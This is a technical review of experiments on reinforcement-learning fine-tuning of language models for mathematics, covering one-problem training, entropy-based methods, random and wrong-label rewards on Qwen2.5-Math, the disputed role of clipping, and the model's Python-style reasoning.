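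The reward probably allowed this because it depended only on the final answer. Once the model reliably produced 12.8, random text in the middle of the response did not lower its reward, and the entropy term encouraged varied output. The damage stayed largely confined to the one prompt that training had repeated more than a million times.

### Reflection words late in training

Wang and colleagues also counted how many responses to the six benchmarks contained "rethink", "recheck" or "recalculate". The base model already produced some such responses, as other base models did in earlier tests. The count rose during training on the sail problem or the circle problem, especially after about step 1,250, but fell slightly during training on all 1,209 problems.

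The team takes the rise in reflective phrases as a sign of more complex reasoning. The timing rules out reflection as the cause of most of the improvement in the sail run, since MATH-500 accuracy had already reached 72.2 per cent by step 1,300, with only 1.8 points, or nine questions, still to gain. Reflection could have contributed more in the circle run, where more of the improvement came late. But the model trained on 1,209 problems reached the same accuracy while using these phrases less, so the gain did not require a rise in their use.

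Reflection may not have caused even the gain on the last nine questions. Around the same stage, responses to the training problem grew much longer and entropy rose. Higher entropy generally makes uncommon words, such as "recheck", more frequent. To test whether entropy explains the increase, researchers could repeat the run without the entropy term and see whether words like "recheck" still become more frequent.

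The counts support the claim that training on one problem changed how often a latent behaviour appeared in responses to other problems. This change occurred more than a thousand steps after the model had learned to solve the training problem.

### The same problem with other models

The team ranked the problems using Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, but training on the sail problem also improved some other models. The table gives averages over the six benchmarks.

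| Model | Before training | Sail problem only | 1,209 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6 | 35.0 | 35.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4 | 40.2 | 42.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.0 | 15.0 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 35.6 | 37.1 | 38.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4 | 44.3 | 49.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5 | 19.0 | 19.8 |

On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 51.0 to 79.2 per cent when trained on the sail problem alone, slightly above the 78.6 it reached with the full set. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rose only from 40.8 to 45.8 with the one problem, and to 43.2 with the full set. Llama's training was also unstable, with scores starting to fall before step 200 in almost every run.

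Training on one problem came close to matching training on the full set of 1,209 only in the Qwen2.5-Math base models, or where neither achieved much. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B and the DeepSeek model both gained clearly more from the full set. The fourth row of the table suggests why the mathematical base models had so much to gain. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, Alibaba's own fine-tuned version of the base model in the first row, scored 35.6 before any of this training, roughly what the base model scored after training on one problem.

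Shao and colleagues repeated one-problem training on ten models, four from the Qwen family and six from the Llama and OLMo families. All the Qwen models improved, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 26.0 points on MATH-500. The other models often gained nothing. Wang co-authored this study too, so it is not an independent replication. The ten-model comparison covers the first 100 steps, enough to test the large early gain but not the slow improvement after saturation.

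### Removing the reward and changing the answer

To find out which part of the training was responsible, Wang and colleagues removed parts of the formula one at a time. The formula had four parts: the policy loss, which carries the rewards; the entropy term; weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at each update; and a KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting far from its starting point. The researchers then restored the full formula and changed the label. The table shows the best MATH-500 score in each run.

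| Training on the sail problem | MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|
| All parts removed | 39.8 |
| Weight decay and KL penalty only | 39.0 |
| Entropy term only | 63.4 |
| Policy loss only | 71.8 |
| Full formula, label 12.8 | 74.8 |
| Full formula, label 12.7 | 73.4 |
| Full formula, label 4 | 57.0 |
| Full formula, label 929725 | 64.4 |

The model does not change when all the parts are removed, so 39.8 is a fairer baseline for this table than 36.0. The policy loss alone produces most of the gain. Weight decay makes no noticeable difference, which distinguishes this late improvement from "grokking". Grokking depends strongly on weight decay, and occurs when a small network memorises its training data and suddenly generalises much later.

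Training with the more accurate label, 12.7, instead of 12.8 made no real difference, and the two runs ended within 1.4 points of each other. This was despite more than half of the base model's responses already matching 12.7, compared with about 1 in 16 for 12.8. The improvement on other problems evidently did not come from learning the value of the cube root.

The other two labels, 929725 and 4, were badly wrong. The model could not guess 929725, so it never earned a reward and the policy loss had no effect. It scored 64.4, about the same as when trained with the entropy term and no policy loss. The base model did sometimes answer 4, so training could reinforce those responses until the model gave that answer reliably. It then scored 57.0, about seven points lower than with 929725.

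Rewarding the answer 12.8 worked better than rewarding 4 by almost 18 points, which shows that reinforcement alone isn't enough to bring out the model's abilities. It matters which responses the rewards favour. A response that reaches 12.8 is sound until the last decimal place, while one that reaches 4 contains a serious mistake, which training then reinforces. Each result comes from a single reported run, but the gap is too large for variation between checkpoints to explain easily.

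Wrong labels did less harm when they were random and mixed with correct ones. When random wrong answers replaced 60 per cent of the labels in the full set, the model still scored 71.8 per cent. When they replaced 90 per cent, it scored 67.8 per cent, lower than after training on the sail problem alone, even though about 120 correct labels remained.

### Raising and lowering entropy

The 63.4 per cent from the entropy term alone is the strangest figure in the table, because that run used no answers or rewards of any kind. For a single next-token prediction, the entropy is

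$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\,\log p(v)$$

where the sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary. With logarithms to base 2, a model that divides its probability evenly between two tokens has an entropy of 1 bit. If it gives them 90 and 10 per cent, the entropy is 0.47 bits.

Training on the entropy term raises *H*. Wang and colleagues got their best result for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B after 20 steps. Four steps raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 51.0 to 57.2 per cent. Ten steps raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's from 40.8 to 47.8 per cent, slightly above the 45.8 per cent it reached with the sail problem and a reward. Further training of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B drove its accuracy to zero as its output became random. The team suspects that corrected formatting explains the early gains but did not test this.

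Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *One-shot Entropy Minimization*, lowered *H* instead. They trained on one prompt without its answer, and the example they print is the same sail problem. At each step the model wrote 64 responses, and the update made it more certain of the tokens it had generated. They reasoned that correct answers usually have lower entropy than wrong ones, so a more confident model should be right more often. After ten steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 rose from 53.0 to 78.8 per cent, about the same score as after training on one problem with a reward.

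That figure comes from an exceptionally good run. Gao and colleagues trained 13,440 models, and with identical settings the average score could differ by a factor of two between random seeds. They report peak performance, and they chose a sampling temperature of 0.5 partly because results varied more between runs, which gave a better chance of a high peak. The method is also not entirely free of labels, because they selected a prompt that the model answered correctly only some of the time, which requires knowing the answer.

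The benefit also depended heavily on the model. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 59.8 to 67.4 per cent on MATH-500, but its instruction-tuned version slipped from 77.0 to 76.4. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 49.0 to 42.6, although it improved on AMC. A Qwen model that had already gone through reinforcement learning fell from 76.8 to 73.0. Even when the method worked, scores peaked at around step 10 and then declined while entropy kept falling. Gao and colleagues conclude that the method reshapes the model's existing distribution and is not really a way of learning, which fits both the quick gain and the later decline.

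Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, lowered entropy on a larger scale. They tried fine-tuning on the model's own unlabelled outputs, reinforcement learning with low entropy as the only reward, and adjusting the token scores while the model writes. With a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, they report that the reinforcement learning version matched or beat GRPO trained on 60,000 labelled examples. The third method is the most informative about where the skills come from, because it changes no parameters, so the model must already have had any abilities it brought out. With this method, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model matched or beat GPT-4o on SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming.

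Some of these gains can come from better instruction-following. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) found that lowering entropy improved results across several model families. The gains were especially large in Qwen2.5-Math models, whose scores started at or near zero because they often failed to follow the prompt.

### Reinforcing every response

Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology*, used a third kind of training without rewards. They gave every response an advantage of 1, whether it was right or wrong, instead of calculating advantages from rewards. This method does not directly raise or lower entropy.

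The model then becomes more likely to write whatever it has just written. These updates cancel out when averaged over every response it could produce, because its probabilities must add up to one. But in a finite sample, the responses that happen to appear gain probability at the expense of those that do not. Over hundreds of steps, this can narrow the model's output towards the responses it already tended to write.

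The team compares the method to Edward Tolman's "latent learning" experiments, in which rats explored a maze without food and then found their way quickly once food appeared. The researchers trained six instruction-tuned models on school and competition mathematics, and each model's average score across six benchmarks rose. The three Llama models gained 4.3 to 12.9 points, and the three Qwen models gained 2.4 to 3.0. Training with ordinary rewards afterwards gave averages 0.4 to 3.1 points higher than training with rewards throughout.

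The Qwen gains depend on very few questions. The seven-billion-parameter model gained 3.0 points on average, of which 2.2 came from four more correct answers on AIME 2024. For each of the two smaller Qwen models, five more correct answers on AMC accounted for 2.1 points of the average gain. On MATH-500, which has far more questions, the three models' scores changed by +0.4, −1.6 and +3.8 points.

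The Llama gains are larger but start from surprisingly low scores. Xiong and colleagues measured the untrained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct at 26.2 per cent on MATH-500, while Wang and colleagues measured the same model at 40.8. Its best score after unrewarded training was also 40.8. Training may therefore only have recovered performance the model already had under another team's test conditions.

Xiong and colleagues also offer a proof that this training cannot make the model worse, assuming that the model generating the responses favours more useful tokens wherever it differs from the original model. The two models are identical at the start of training, so the proof guarantees no improvement at that point. It describes how training could preserve a helpful tendency, but not how that tendency would arise.

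### When opposite pressures both help

Raising entropy and lowering it both improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Raising it for four steps added 6.2 points on MATH-500, while the best run of lowering it added 25.8. The direction seems to matter, even allowing for the selection of the best result. It is unclear why raising entropy helps at all.

The testing method partly explains this result. Wang and colleagues evaluated MATH-500 at a temperature of zero, so the model always chose the most probable token. Spreading probability more widely changes the response only if a different token becomes the most probable. The score must therefore have risen because training changed which token was most probable at some points in the responses, and an update that raises average entropy can do this as easily as one that lowers it.

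Both gains may come from reducing the repetition that spoils many Qwen2.5-Math responses. On MATH-500, about 40 per cent of responses from the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 20 per cent from the seven-billion-parameter model ended in repeated text, compared with about 2 per cent for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Higher entropy could help a model leave a loop by making the repeated token less dominant, while lower entropy could keep it from entering one. Either way, more solutions would reach an answer without the model getting better at mathematics. This is a conjecture, but it would explain why both gains appear within a few steps and why neither lasts.

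If something like this is right, neither "exploration" nor "confidence" adequately explains the early gains. The base model was performing well below its ability, and several unrelated changes could bring it closer, including a change to the prompt. When Wang and colleagues placed the sail problem and a solution the model had written before each test question, the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 75.4 per cent on MATH-500, compared with 79.2 after training on the problem. Its average across six benchmarks was 37.4, compared with 40.2 after training.

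The smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, fits this account less well. It averaged 25.5 over the six benchmarks with the same worked example in its prompt, 25.0 with entropy training alone, and 35.0 after training on the sail problem with a reward. The extra ten points may still be elicitation, since the reward could only select among responses that the model produced itself, but neither the worked example nor entropy training alone was enough to obtain them.

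## Random and incorrect rewards on Qwen2.5-Math

If several unrelated changes can raise Qwen2.5-Math's scores, an improvement after training on correct answers does not show that the model needed those answers. Shao and colleagues tested this by changing the reward rule while keeping the rest of the training almost the same. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 300 steps on DeepScaleR, a public collection of mathematics problems. They split each step's 1,024 rollouts into eight updates of 128. The training formula had no entropy term, so the entropy bonus that improved some of the one-problem runs cannot explain these results.

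### Five rules for giving a reward

Before training, the model scored 49.4 per cent on MATH-500. The table gives each rule and the resulting scores. The scores at step 300 are averages over ten steps, which smooths out some of the variation between neighbouring checkpoints.

| Reward | A rollout earns 1 if | Step 150 (%) | Step 300 (%) | Final gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified answer | its answer matches the known answer | 78.2 | 78.5 | +29.1 |
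| Majority vote | its answer matches the base model's most common answer in 64 samples | 76.4 | 76.5 | +27.1 |
| Wrong label | its answer matches that most common answer, on problems where the common answer is wrong | 73.6 | 73.5 | +24.1 |
| Random | a coin toss succeeds, with probability ½ | 65.0 | 70.8 | +21.4 |
| Format | it contains a non-empty `\boxed{}` | 71.4 | 63.2 | +13.8 |

The wrong-label run also used different problems. Shao and colleagues labelled every training problem by majority vote, compared the labels with the known answers, and kept only the problems whose label was wrong. The final gain was only three points smaller than with the full majority-vote set. Selecting the problems required the known answers, so this run used outside information, even though no rollout earned a reward for matching a known answer.

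A score on 500 questions has a standard error of about two points, so the verified and majority-vote runs are hard to tell apart. The order of the last two rows changed during training. At step 150 the format reward was 6.4 points ahead of the random reward, but it lost about eight points in the second half of training and was 7.6 points behind by step 300.

The figures also changed between releases. In May 2025, Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a post by the co-author Nathan Lambert, reported gains of 24.6 points for verified answers, 19.8 for format and 15.8 for random rewards. Each differs from the June figure by 4.5 to 6 points, and format is again ahead of random. Both releases support the claim that every rule produces a large gain on this model, but neither supports a firm ranking of the format and random rewards.

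Shao and colleagues describe similar trends on AMC, but the AMC gains in their text for the format, wrong-label and random rewards are identical to the MATH-500 gains, which looks like a copying error. On AIME 2024, the verified reward added 15.3 points, while the format, wrong-label and random rewards each added 10.2 or 10.3 points, which is about three of the 30 problems.

Most of the benefit disappeared on AIME 2025. The verified reward kept a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. With eight attempts at each of 30 problems, that is between one fewer and about eleven more correct attempts out of 240. Shao and colleagues suggest that the newer questions are less similar to what Qwen learned in pretraining, which leaves less for a spurious reward to bring out. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes such unreliable results to contamination.

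### The same rewards on other models

Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment on eight more models with the same set-up. The table covers the four models in their main comparison, each trained with six signals: the five rewards above and training on a single problem.

| Model | MATH-500 before training (%) | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4 | gains from all six signals, +13.8 to +29.1 |
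| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6 | gains from all six signals, +13.2 to +34.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.8 | two gains, +7.4 and +7.2; losses from the other four |
| OLMo2-7B | 9.0 | +15.5 from verified answers; no more than +0.4 from any other signal |

Qwen2.5-7B gained from every reward, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost as many as 11.5 points. Shao and colleagues attribute this difference mainly to pretraining, noting that models from the same family tended to respond alike. Neither the starting score nor the algorithm explains it, since the two models started within five points of each other and were trained the same way.

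Reward accuracy mattered most clearly for OLMo2-7B. Rewarding verified answers raised its score from 9.0 to 24.5 per cent, but no other reward helped. Even majority voting failed, perhaps because the most common answer from a model that solves so few problems is often wrong.

Random rewards were the least dependable signal within the Qwen family, and smaller models benefited less from them. With random rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B needed more than 100 steps before its score rose, compared with fewer than 50 for the other rewards, and it gained only 4.9 points on AMC. Shao and colleagues conjecture that larger models retain more from pretraining for a spurious reward to bring out.

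Models that had already gone through reinforcement learning also gained little. In tests on two instruction-tuned Qwen models and a Llama model trained with the Tülu 3 recipe, almost no reward helped, and the Qwen models barely improved even with verified answers. If earlier training had already made the useful behaviours common, more training of the same kind would add little, whatever the reward rule.

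Test-time reinforcement learning, a published method, shows the same pattern. It trains on the test questions without their answers, using the model's majority-vote answers as labels and updating them as the model changes. It worked consistently on Qwen models but, with few exceptions, did little for others. General conclusions about reinforcement learning in many papers were based on Qwen alone, and Shao and colleagues recommend checking them on other models.

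### What a wrong label still rewards

Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 24.1 points with a wrong-label reward, although the theory in Gupta and Joshi's survey predicts collapse because J is negative for such a reward. The prediction fails because the formula for J assumes that the chance of a mistaken reward depends only on whether the response is right or wrong. With a wrong label, that chance also depends on *which* wrong answer the response gives.

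Suppose that in a group of eight rollouts, three match the incorrect label, one reaches the correct answer, two reach other wrong answers, and two hit the length limit before finishing. The three matching rollouts each get an advantage of +1.29, and the other five each get −0.77. The update does harm by penalising the correct solution, but it also penalises the two unfinished rollouts and reinforces three that worked through the problem and stated an answer.

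Shao and colleagues propose two reasons why the benefit of training on wrong labels can outweigh the harm. First, many wrong labels are close to the right answer, so the reward reinforces reasoning that is mostly sound. Second, a rollout can match a label only if the checker can extract an answer from it, so the reward also works as a format reward. They did not test these explanations separately. The one-problem experiments support the first, since rewarding the slightly wrong answer 12.8 worked far better than rewarding the badly wrong answer 4.

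*Reasoning or Memorization?* distinguishes the wrong-label reward from an "inverted" reward, which gives 1 to every incorrect response and 0 to every correct one. People could easily call either rule an "incorrect reward". But under the inverted rule, even a rollout that rambles without answering would get a reward of 1, so the rule lacks both of the advantages that Shao and colleagues describe.

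Some of the labels that Shao and colleagues treated as wrong may also be right. They built them in a similar way to *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, which used a model's own wrong answers as labels. Gupta and Joshi report that 16.4 per cent of that paper's labels were correct, because the stored answers were incomplete or the checker had missed an equivalent form. Training entirely on such labels lowered that paper's MATH-500 score by 9.0 points compared with training on correct labels. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, the gain from wrong labels was 5.0 points smaller than the gain from verified ones.

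### How a coin toss can move a model

None of this applies to random rewards. A coin toss favours neither near misses nor finished solutions.

Random rewards give no average push towards correct answers, however often the model is right. When most of the rewarded answers are correct, most of the penalised answers are correct too, as in the earlier example with six correct rollouts out of eight. So random rewards can't have worked just because most of the rewarded answers were correct.

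When a fair coin toss decides the reward for each rollout in a group of 16, roughly half of the rollouts receive an advantage near +1 and the rest receive one near −1. Each update therefore changes the parameters in a direction that depends on which rollouts were rewarded. Over many updates these changes tend to cancel, but never exactly, so a model can drift some distance by chance.

Shao and colleagues propose that clipping gives a direction to this otherwise directionless drift. The algorithm makes eight updates from each batch of rollouts, so after the first update the token probabilities have moved from their values at sampling and can reach the limit of a 20 per cent change. A token that started at a probability of 0.85 would hit the upper limit only at 1.02, which is impossible, so clipping never stops its rise. A token that started at 0.02 hits the limit at 0.024. Clipping therefore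 leaves the model's common choices more room to grow than its rare ones.

Whether this bias helps depends on what the model commonly does. Qwen2.5-Math-7B writes Python in 65 per cent of its responses to MATH-500, and those responses are more often correct than the rest, so strengthening its habits could raise its score. A model whose habits are not associated with correct answers would not benefit. Shao and colleagues use this to explain why random rewards help Qwen but not Llama or OLMo.

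They also varied the probability of giving a reward of 1, using 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.001 and 0. With a probability of 0, every reward is the same, so the model does not change. With each of the other probabilities, the MATH-500 score fluctuated at first, then eventually rose by 15 to 20 points and stayed high. The main difference was how long the rise took.

The model reached a similar score even at a reward rate of 0.001, where only about one of the 64 groups in each step contains any reward. The other 63 provide no training signal. In the group with a reward, the rewarded rollout has an advantage of +3.87 and each of the other 15 has −0.26.

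### Training without clipping

If clipping produces the gain, the gain should disappear without it. Shao and colleagues tested this by disabling clipping in three ways: deleting the clipping step from the code, enlarging each update to cover all 1,024 rollouts, and sampling only eight problems at a time. The last two methods allow only one update per batch, so the model being trained is still the model that generated the rollouts. Its probabilities haven't changed, so clipping is never triggered.

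With clipping, random rewards added about 21 points and the share of responses containing Python rose. Without clipping, neither change appeared reliably in up to 650 steps. The average probability the model assigned to its own tokens also rose with clipping and stayed roughly constant without it, as the hypothesis predicts.

In repeat runs with different random seeds, deleting the clipping step made training extremely erratic, but some of those runs still reached high accuracy. The single-update runs were stable, but they made only an eighth as many updates, which alone might explain why their accuracy stayed flat. On average, the unclipped runs showed no meaningful improvement, whereas the clipped runs improved consistently. The experiment shows that clipping made gains from random rewards more reliable, but that a model can also gain without it.

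Oertell, Zhan and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, but their clipped runs were less consistent. GRPO raised performance with one seed and lowered it with another. They also tested RLOO, which compares each rollout's reward with the average for the others in its group and does no clipping, and REBEL, which fits changes in the model's probabilities to differences in reward. With both, performance stayed flat under random rewards and rose only when the rewards were accurate.

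To look for a bias outside language models, the team built a problem with two actions that were equally good on average. GRPO drifted towards whichever action was more likely at the start. REINFORCE, the standard algorithm without GRPO's modifications, showed no preference. This supports the direction of bias that Shao and colleagues propose, in a setting simple enough to exclude anything special about Qwen or mathematics. It is weak evidence of the size of the effect in a language model.

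Another experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey suggests that a Qwen model does not improve under every uninformative reward. The experiment used PPO, which also clips its updates, and reversed all the rewards on a random share of the questions. With 40 per cent of questions reversed, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0 per cent on MATH-500, compared with 75.9 per cent with accurate rewards. With 50 per cent reversed, J is zero, as it is for a coin toss, and the model learned nothing. This does not directly contradict the 21-point gain, because reversing rewards for whole questions is a different kind of noise.

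### Whether clipping is strong enough

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same data with the same group size, learning rate and clipping limit, but with different training software. Over several runs, performance on MATH-500 often improved when they disabled clipping and could decline when they enabled it, nearly the opposite of the earlier result.

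They argue that clipping happens too rarely to matter much. In their runs, it affected at most 0.2 per cent of tokens, and about 0.1 per cent on average. From this rate, they calculate that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the clipping correction, and conclude that the correction provides no meaningful learning signal.

The calculation compares sizes without regard to direction, so the ratio alone cannot refute the original explanation. Under random rewards the ordinary part is noise, which largely cancels over many updates, while a bias accumulates. The accumulated noise grows roughly with the square root of the number of updates, so a bias one-seventeenth as large that always pointed the same way would overtake it after about 17², or 289, updates. A 300-step run contains 2,400. Clipping corrections need not all point the same way, so this does not show that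 the original explanation is correct. The runs that improved without clipping are better evidence against it.

Chen and colleagues describe a different role for clipping. In their runs, entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. They also derive that, for a choice between two options, unclipped random rewards should raise entropy on average when the likelier option has a probability above about 0.82, and lower it when the probabilities are closer to even. A model that is confident about most of its tokens could therefore become less confident when trained on random rewards without clipping.

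Lower entropy means that the model concentrates on what it already tends to write, which Shao and colleagues also inferred from the rising token probabilities. The two teams disagree about whether this concentration causes the higher scores. Chen and colleagues saw scores improve both while entropy was rising and while it was falling, so they deny that either direction is enough to raise scores. Their evidence fits the earlier finding that raising and lowering entropy could each improve Qwen2.5-Math-7B for a few steps.

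### Strong models and easy problems

In place of the clipping explanation, Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards help a model that is already strong relative to its training problems. They call the relevant quantity damage. It is the amount of advantage that correct rollouts would receive from a perfect checker but lose when a coin decides. If *n* of *G* rollouts are correct, the damage has

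$$\text{mean} = \frac{n(G-n)}{G}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{n(G-n)}{4G}$$

With 8 of 16 rollouts correct, the mean damage is 4 and the standard deviation is 1. With 14 correct, the mean is 1.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.66. A strong model therefore suffers less damage on average, and its training should fluctuate less. Chen and colleagues observed that models starting near 70 per cent accuracy had smoother training curves than models starting near 50 per cent. They also prove that when most rollouts are correct, more of the damage comes from correct rollouts that miss a reward and less from wrong rollouts that receive one.

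When DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on reasoning text, was trained with random rewards and no clipping, its score on MATH-500 rose from 65.6 to 76.6 per cent within 100 steps. Around step 150, its updates became uncontrollably large and the score dropped sharply. With clipping, it made gains comparable to those of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not.

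They also changed the difficulty of the training problems by replacing DeepScaleR with past AIME questions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's performance then fluctuated for 20 passes through the data without real improvement, while the distilled Llama model and the larger QwQ-32B both improved steadily in the early passes.

These results show that random rewards can improve models other than Qwen2.5-Math. Shao and colleagues found that Llama models got worse under random rewards, but they did not test one with this much training in reasoning. The results fit both explanations. Shao and colleagues could also have predicted the gain, because a stronger model has more useful habits to amplify.

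The theory of damage explains steadiness better than it explains improvement. If *n* of *G* rollouts are correct, a perfect checker would give them a total advantage of *n*(*G* − *n*)/*G*. The mean damage is the same amount, so the average push towards correct answers is zero for strong and weak models alike. The formula is also symmetrical, so a model with 2 correct rollouts out of 16 has the same mean damage as one with 14. The result about missed and mistaken rewards does distinguish these two cases, but it describes how the loss is divided and doesn't change the average push.

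Chen and colleagues also conclude that contamination does not account for the gains, because the weaker Qwen model may be contaminated and did not improve as much. The distilled Llama model is weak evidence for this, since they describe both its base model and its teacher as contaminated on MATH-500. It may also have scored higher just because it finished more of its responses, since reasoning models write long responses and the runs capped them at 8,192 tokens.

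Chance and a low starting point together might explain much of the disagreement between the teams. If Qwen2.5-Math-7B performs well below its ability under the standard prompt, random changes to its parameters could improve it more often than they harm it, with or without clipping. Clipping could then make the changes more orderly without causing them. Nobody has tested this properly. A proper test would need many seeds for each setting, the same software and prompt throughout, and equal numbers of updates.

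### What the authors now claim

The first version of *Spurious Rewards*, from June 2025, proposed clipping only as a conjectured mechanism, and its abstract left the exact mechanism as "a topic for future work". The abstract also concluded that training must somehow be bringing out useful reasoning that the model had learned in pretraining.

In the revised version of February 2026, Shao and colleagues dropped that reservation. The new abstract attributes the gain from random rewards to the clipping bias, which it says can amplify behaviours the model already strongly favours. It also adds a stronger warning that random rewards can produce large gains on Qwen models "that do not reflect genuine capability improvements". The abstract for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, makes the same claims.

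The warning is better supported than the mechanism. Chen and colleagues' runs without clipping are still hard to reconcile with the revised explanation, but the warning depends only on the gains and the fact that a coin toss carries no information about mathematics. In a summary written for the conference, Shao and colleagues recommend that researchers include a spurious reward as a control whenever they test a new training method. In their own MATH-500 results, the verified reward produced a gain of 29.1 points, 7.7 more than the coin-toss reward.

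## Python-style reasoning in Qwen2.5-Math

Shao and colleagues think clipping strengthens Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tendency to use code reasoning. The model writes Python in its solution and then predicts the output, without running the code.

One randomly chosen question from MATH-500 asks for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3) in simplest radical form. Qwen2.5-Math-7B writes out the distance formula, substitutes the coordinates and then writes a Python program to compute the result. The program subtracts the coordinates, applies `math.sqrt` and prints the distance. Below it, the model writes "output: 10.816653826391969". The model generated this number token by token, like the rest of the response, and it is correct to 14 decimal places.

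A decimal does not answer the question, so the model goes back to the formula:

$$d = \sqrt{(-6)^2 + 9^2} = \sqrt{117} = 3\sqrt{13}$$

The model could have done this algebra without the program. In another example, it worked out the polar coordinates of a point by hand and then wrote code to confirm them. The program mattered more when the model converted 999 to base six. It described repeated division, wrote a function to carry it out, and took its answer, 4323, from output it had invented. The correct answer is 4343.

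### Which models write code

Shao and colleagues search for the string "python", so they count the distance problem and the base-six problem the same way, although only the base-six answer depended on the code. Four of their ten models wrote code on MATH-500 before reinforcement learning.

| Model | Responses with code (%) | Accuracy with code (%) | Accuracy without code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0 | 60.9 | 28.0 |
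| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6 | 52.6 | 17.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2 | 39.9 | 61.5 |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0 | 21.0 | 40.0 |

The two Qwen2.5-Math models were far more accurate when they used code. Shao and colleagues call Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo2-7B-SFT "Bad-Code" models because they almost always used code but were less accurate with it. They call the Llama models, OLMo2-7B and the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B "No-Code" models because these never wrote code.

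The evidence that code hurts is thin for OLMo2-7B-SFT, which left code out of only ten responses and got four of them right. But the model does show that a training stage other than reinforcement learning can make the habit of writing code nearly universal without making it useful. The base model, OLMo2-7B, never wrote code, and after instruction tuning it did so 98 per cent of the time.

The 28.0 per cent for Qwen2.5-Math-7B comes from the text of the June 2025 version of *Spurious Rewards*. The authors' own table has 35.0 per cent in its place, but only the lower figure reproduces the model's overall score:

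$$0.65 \times 60.9 + 0.35 \times 28.0 = 49.4$$

With 35.0 the total would be 51.8. The figures for the other three models reproduce their overall scores. The 35.0 may be a slip, since it is also the percentage of responses without code. In the abstract of the February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues repeat that the share of responses with code rose from 65 to over 90 per cent under spurious rewards, but they do not give accuracy with and without code.

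Writing code may not account for all of the 33-point gap in accuracy. The model may use code on questions that suit that approach, or its responses without code may fail for another reason. For example, Shao and colleagues noticed that responses with code were less prone to endless repetition.

### Code during training

Under majority-vote, format and wrong-label rewards, the share of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses containing code jumped to about 90 per cent within 15 steps. Under random rewards it climbed more slowly but eventually reached 95.6 per cent. Accuracy rose along with it.

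Verified rewards also sharply increased the share of responses containing code early in training, but that share then fell as the model became more accurate without code. Shao and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was learning something new from accurate rewards, and not only using an existing habit more often.

Their detailed results for step 150 make it possible to work out how accurate each style had become by then.

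| Reward | Responses with code (%) | Accuracy with code (%) | Accuracy without code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65.0 | 60.9 | 28.0 |
| Verified answer | 47.4 | 73.8 | 82.1 |
| Majority vote | 72.4 | 74.0 | 82.6 |
| Wrong label | 86.0 | 72.1 | 82.9 |
| Random | 82.0 | 61.7 | 80.0 |
| Format | 93.2 | 71.0 | 76.5 |

At this step only the format run was above 90 per cent, and the verified run had dropped well below its starting point. The accuracy of responses without code, in the last column, is more surprising. It was 28 per cent before training, and after training with any of the five rewards it was higher than the accuracy of responses with code. The model may have answered without code mainly when questions were easier, which would inflate these figures. Checking this requires following the same questions through training.

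### Splitting the gain by strategy

Shao and colleagues did this by sorting the 500 questions into four groups. The model answered some with code both before and after training and some in words both times. On others it switched from code to words or from words to code. For each group *d* they calculated a contribution score, the group's share of the total improvement:

$$C_d = \frac{\text{correct in } d \text{ after} - \text{correct in } d \text{ before}}{\text{correct overall after} - \text{correct overall before}}$$

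On average over the five rewards, 58.3 per cent of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain came from questions where the model switched from words to code. Questions it answered in words both times contributed 21.4 per cent, those it answered with code both times 11.6 per cent, and those where it switched from code to words 8.6 per cent.

The average hides large differences between rewards. The next table gives the number of additional correct answers in each group at step 150. Some of the published group sizes for the wrong-label and random runs do not add up to 500, so the counts for those runs use the sizes implied by the published totals.

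| Reward | Code both times | Code to words | Words to code | Words both times | Share from words to code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified answer | +14 | +32 | +36 | +62 | 25% |
| Majority vote | +24 | +14 | +68 | +29 | 50% |
| Wrong label | +28 | +4 | +71 | +18 | 59% |
| Format | +21 | −2 | +83 | +8 | 75% |
| Random | −9 | +7 | +64 | +16 | 82% |

Most of the gain from random rewards came from questions on which the model switched to code. Those questions accounted for only a quarter of the gain from rewards based on verified answers, where the largest contribution came from questions on which the model never used code.

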